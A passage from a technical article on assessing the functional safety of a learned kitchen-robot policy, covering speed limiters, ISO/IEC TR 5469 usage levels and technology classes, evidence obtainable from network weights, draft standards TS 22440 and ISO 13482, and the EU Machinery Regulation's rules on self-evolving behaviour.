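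The interface can also hide mistakes. In the 32-bit floating-point format, some bit patterns mean "not a number", the result of calculations such as infinity minus infinity. A network whose sums overflow can output this value. A limiter with the rule "if the speed is above 0.25, set it to 0.25" lets it through, because the comparison is false. A safer limiter passes on only values between 0 and 0.25 and replaces everything else.

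A laboratory can test the separation between the policy and the limiter by replacing the policy with a program that commands full speed towards a dummy hand, then sends random numbers, and finally sends no commands. If the arm keeps to its limit each time, the result does not depend on the weights, and the manufacturer has a good argument that new weights do not require a new assessment of the limiter.

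The laboratory also has to test the limiter with broken hardware, and the amendment's new clause 22.63 provides a recent model for this. It covers appliances with a door or cover that shields the user from harmful light, such as light from an ultraviolet lamp. If an electronic circuit provides the protection when someone opens the door, the laboratory repeats the test with one electronic fault at a time, and again with electromagnetic disturbances. If the circuit is programmable, its software must control the faults in the general fault table and be evaluated under Annex R. Following this model for the arm, the laboratory would break one electronic part at a time while the substitute program commands full speed.

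The limiter has to pass that combination because the policy is labelled Class A. Nobody relies on the policy, so an assessor has to assume that it may command a fast swing at any moment. Under the 2007 test, the limiter is then Class C if its failure alone lets the pan hit the cook. The manufacturer would contradict the Class A label by arguing that the limiter is Class B because an accident also requires a mistake by the policy, since that argument relies on the policy to behave well most of the time. A clutch that slips before the arm can injure anyone would be a better reason for the lower class. The choice between the classes matters less under the current wording, as Intertek describes it, because a function that prevents ordinary injuries is Class B anyway.

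### Hazards that software separation does not cover

Software separation protects the limiter's memory and timing from the policy, but it has no effect on what the arm does in the kitchen. The arm could slowly hand a knife to a child while the policy sends only permitted speeds through the interface and the limiter works as specified, because the limiter was not designed to prevent this.

Whether the policy is really Class A therefore depends on the whole list of hazards, including those far from the limiter.

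| Hazard | What prevents it | Does anyone rely on the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The pan swings into the cook | Speed limiter | No |
| The arm mixes cleaning products | A cupboard it cannot open | No |
| The arm hands a knife to a child | Refusal training | Yes |
| The arm leaves a towel on a hot hob | Training examples | Yes |

If any entry in the last column is "yes", the policy performs a safety function, even if the software documents mark it as non-safety-related. The manufacturer can keep knives out of the arm's reach and fit the hob with a sensor that cuts its power. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs evidence about the policy's weights.

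A hazard missing from the list is worse, because the assessor checks the limiter against its specification and finds nothing wrong. The controls standard does not explicitly require a risk assessment, so an assessor who asks only for what it requires may never see such a list.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides presenting a draft of TR 5469, shows the same limit. A supervisor such as the limiter works only if engineers can determine a safe subset of actions, either in advance or during operation. For speed near a person, the safe subset is everything up to 0.25 m/s. For handing over an object, it depends on the object and on who is reaching for it. Where designers have neither a safe subset nor a conventional backup, the slides recommend voting among several learned components, although these can still fail together.

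### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI in safety systems along two axes. One is the usage level, which describes the role of the AI. The arm examples in this table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A learned person detector that triggers the limiter |
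| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network that checks the distance sensor for drift |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the limiter's code |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions by the function | A tool that helps to design a status display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | A policy whose fast swings the limiter has to stop |
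| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, owing to segregation and behaviour control | A network that suggests recipes |

The technology class describes how well engineers can assess the AI. Existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review Class I technology. For Class II, they cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods when it published the report in January 2024. One appliance can contain technology from several classes. The libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

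At Level D, a manufacturer can apply the existing risk reduction concepts to any technology class. At Levels A1 to C, a Class II component needs additional requirements, and there is no known route for a Class III component. AI at these levels may learn only during development, while AI at Level D may continue to learn in use.

A manufacturer whose large policy is Class III therefore needs Level D, which is harder to justify than the limiter's presence suggests. One ISO/IEC example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act (its demand rate), as the arm's policy does. In the earlier fleet of 100,000 arms with hourly limiter tests, a dangerous swing would coincide with a failed limiter about once in 2,000 years. With the same limiter, a retrained policy that commands ten times as many dangerous swings would shorten this to 200 years.

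*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) places a comparable system at Level D. The system's AI is for use while ships take on hydrogen fuel. After a leak, it estimates the leak rate from sensor readings, forecasts how the gas will spread and shows the operators a map with confidence bounds. An independent shutdown system with conventional logic closes the valves when the gas reaches its flammability limit, 4% in air, regardless of the forecast.

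The forecast, however, is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid the shutdown. That lowers the demand rate, so by ISO/IEC's example the system could be Level C. The disagreement is over whether "impact on the safety function" includes how often the function is needed or only whether it works. The case for Level D is weaker for the arm's policy than for the hydrogen forecast, because the policy moves the motor, while the forecast only informs people.

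The manufacturer can strengthen the claim by designing the limiter for permanent demand, which means assuming that the policy always commands a dangerous speed and that somebody is always within reach. Under these assumptions, every dangerous failure of the limiter's hardware causes an accident. At 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a fleet that runs 100 million hours a year would have ten such accidents a year. For the hazards that the limiter covers, this number does not depend on the policy's quality, so retraining cannot raise it. If ten is too many, the limiter needs a second channel, or self-tests that detect a failure and stop the arm before it reaches the cook.

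The hydrogen system also has an advantage over a kitchen because a plain sensor measures its hazard. Flehmig and colleagues note that a conventional controller might not handle images reliably. If the arm can find people only with a camera and a trained detector, the detector is part of the safety function and belongs at Level A1, even if the limiter is hand-written.

### What evidence can a set of weights supply?

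If the manufacturer relies on the weights, either in such a detector or in a policy with no limiter after it, Annex R for appliances and Annex H for controls require broadly similar evidence. The manufacturer can produce all of this evidence for the program that runs the network, but not for the weights.

| Evidence | From the weights |
|---|---|
| Checks for hardware faults | Yes, because a checksum covers them like other data |
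| Safety requirements | Yes, where engineers can express the hazard as a limit |
| Module design and code review | No, because nobody wrote a design for them |
| Static analysis | Only for small networks |
| Validation tests | Yes, for the situations tested |
| Impact analysis after a change | A record of versions and reasons, but no small set of affected behaviours |

ISO/IEC makes a similar division. It compares an AI model without its parameters to a software library or a compiler, which existing principles can cover. The parameters hold the knowledge about the application. Engineers can follow the existing standards if they set the parameters by hand, and sometimes if they analyse and verify trained parameters afterwards.

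A small trained policy shows how this can work. Suppose its speed depends only on the distance *d* to the nearest person:

speed = 0.1 + 0.3 × max(0, *d* − 0.2) + 0.6 × max(0, *d* − 0.5).

The graph of this function consists of straight segments that meet at 0.2 m and 0.5 m. Each segment is highest at one of its ends, so the reviewer needs to calculate only three speeds: 0.1 m/s at 0 m, 0.1 m/s at 0.2 m and 0.19 m/s at 0.5 m. The policy therefore stays below 0.25 m/s at every distance up to 0.5 m, apart from tiny rounding errors. This is stronger evidence than any number of tests and would support treating the policy as Class I, but it does not show that the appliance is safe if the distance sensor is faulty.

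Engineers cannot do this by hand for a network that turns camera images into movements. If they can still find suitable methods, the network is Class II, and ISO/IEC describes how to build the evidence. Developers name the properties they need at each of three stages: acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. They then choose methods for each property and set acceptance criteria. For a person detector, the result might include the following (the numbers are illustrative).

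| Stage | Property | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | Coverage of known hazards | At least 500 scenes for each listed situation, including people behind doors |
| Learning | Repeatability | Ten training runs all meet the limit on missed people |
| Producing outputs | Robustness | At most one missed person in 10,000 test encounters, including steam and dim light |

The manufacturer must also argue that these criteria keep the risk acceptable. It can do so in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. Annex R has no step in which an assessor judges such an argument about training data, so it is hard to predict how assessors would respond to one. ISO/IEC reports that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

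TR 5469 also has a narrower purpose than its title suggests. ISO/IEC lists three steps of risk reduction in order of priority: inherently safe design, protective devices and information for users. The report gives methods only for AI in protective devices, such as a learned detector that stops the arm. Refusal training changes how the arm itself behaves, so it seems closer to safe design, for which the report gives no AI method.

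### TS 22440 and the service robot standard

TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but contains no requirements, so an assessor cannot certify an appliance against it. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, in three parts. They plan to include requirements in Part 1, for use with the applicable functional safety standards. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, Part 2 contains guidance, and a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Part 3 gives examples of application.

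The scope covers both of the manufacturer's arguments, because it includes AI within a safety function, like the learned detector, and conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI, like the limiter. It also covers AI tools for developing safety functions. BSI says the examples will include specific details on machine learning and general points on how security threats can affect safety.

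None of this gives an assessor a finished text. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. In an October 2026 paper, Flehmig and colleagues still describe TS 22440 as a committee draft and write that no standard exists for AI in safety-critical systems. Even after TS 22440 is published, someone will have to work out how its requirements fit Annexes H and R, which use classes instead of the integrity levels of IEC 61508.

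The kitchen arm is also a service robot, and the service robot standard is closer to completion. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the revision of ISO 13482, covers robots for personal and commercial use but excludes industrial and medical ones. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, lists it as in the approval phase, and intends it to replace the 2014 edition.

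The 2024 draft contains a clause on autonomous decisions and actions, with subclauses on safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification and validation. An assessor could use it to ask about the knife and the towel. But the clause is little more than a page long, while the safety-related control system gets about 16 pages. Those pages cover speed control, force control, object sensing and limits to the robot's operating space, most of which a conventional limiter can handle.

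The draft also bases the required reliability of a safety function on the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of avoiding it. A manufacturer could use this method to justify the limiter's failure rate, for which the appliance classes set no number. ISO is also planning *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a standard with rules common to service and industrial robots, but it was only a working draft in April 2026.

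### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive. Under the text that the EU adopted and corrected in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027. An annex in the draft of ISO 13482 relates the draft's clauses to the regulation's essential requirements.

The regulation lists products for which a manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, in certifying conformity. The list includes safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in. A learned person detector could therefore fall under this rule, but a policy with no safety function would not.

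Even with a limiter, a learned policy may have to meet the regulation's general requirement that control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. An arm that wandered from the worktop to a child's high chair could violate this even at 0.1 m/s.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether these rules cover a policy that the manufacturer froze before sale. The ordinary meaning of the word suggests that they do not, because the policy's behaviour no longer evolves. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour during its life, which also suggests changes after sale. However, training did produce the behaviour, and frozen weights are no easier for an assessor to interpret than weights that still change. Excluding frozen policies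 seems the more natural reading, but a manufacturer that relies on it should get the notified body's or the authority's view first. If the appliance downloads new weights every month, it would be harder to argue that the policy is frozen, even if each version stays fixed until the next.

This question will not arise for many appliances, because the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives. A mains-powered kitchen arm for homes may therefore be excluded, but the regulation covers the same arm with the same weights when the manufacturer sells it to restaurants.
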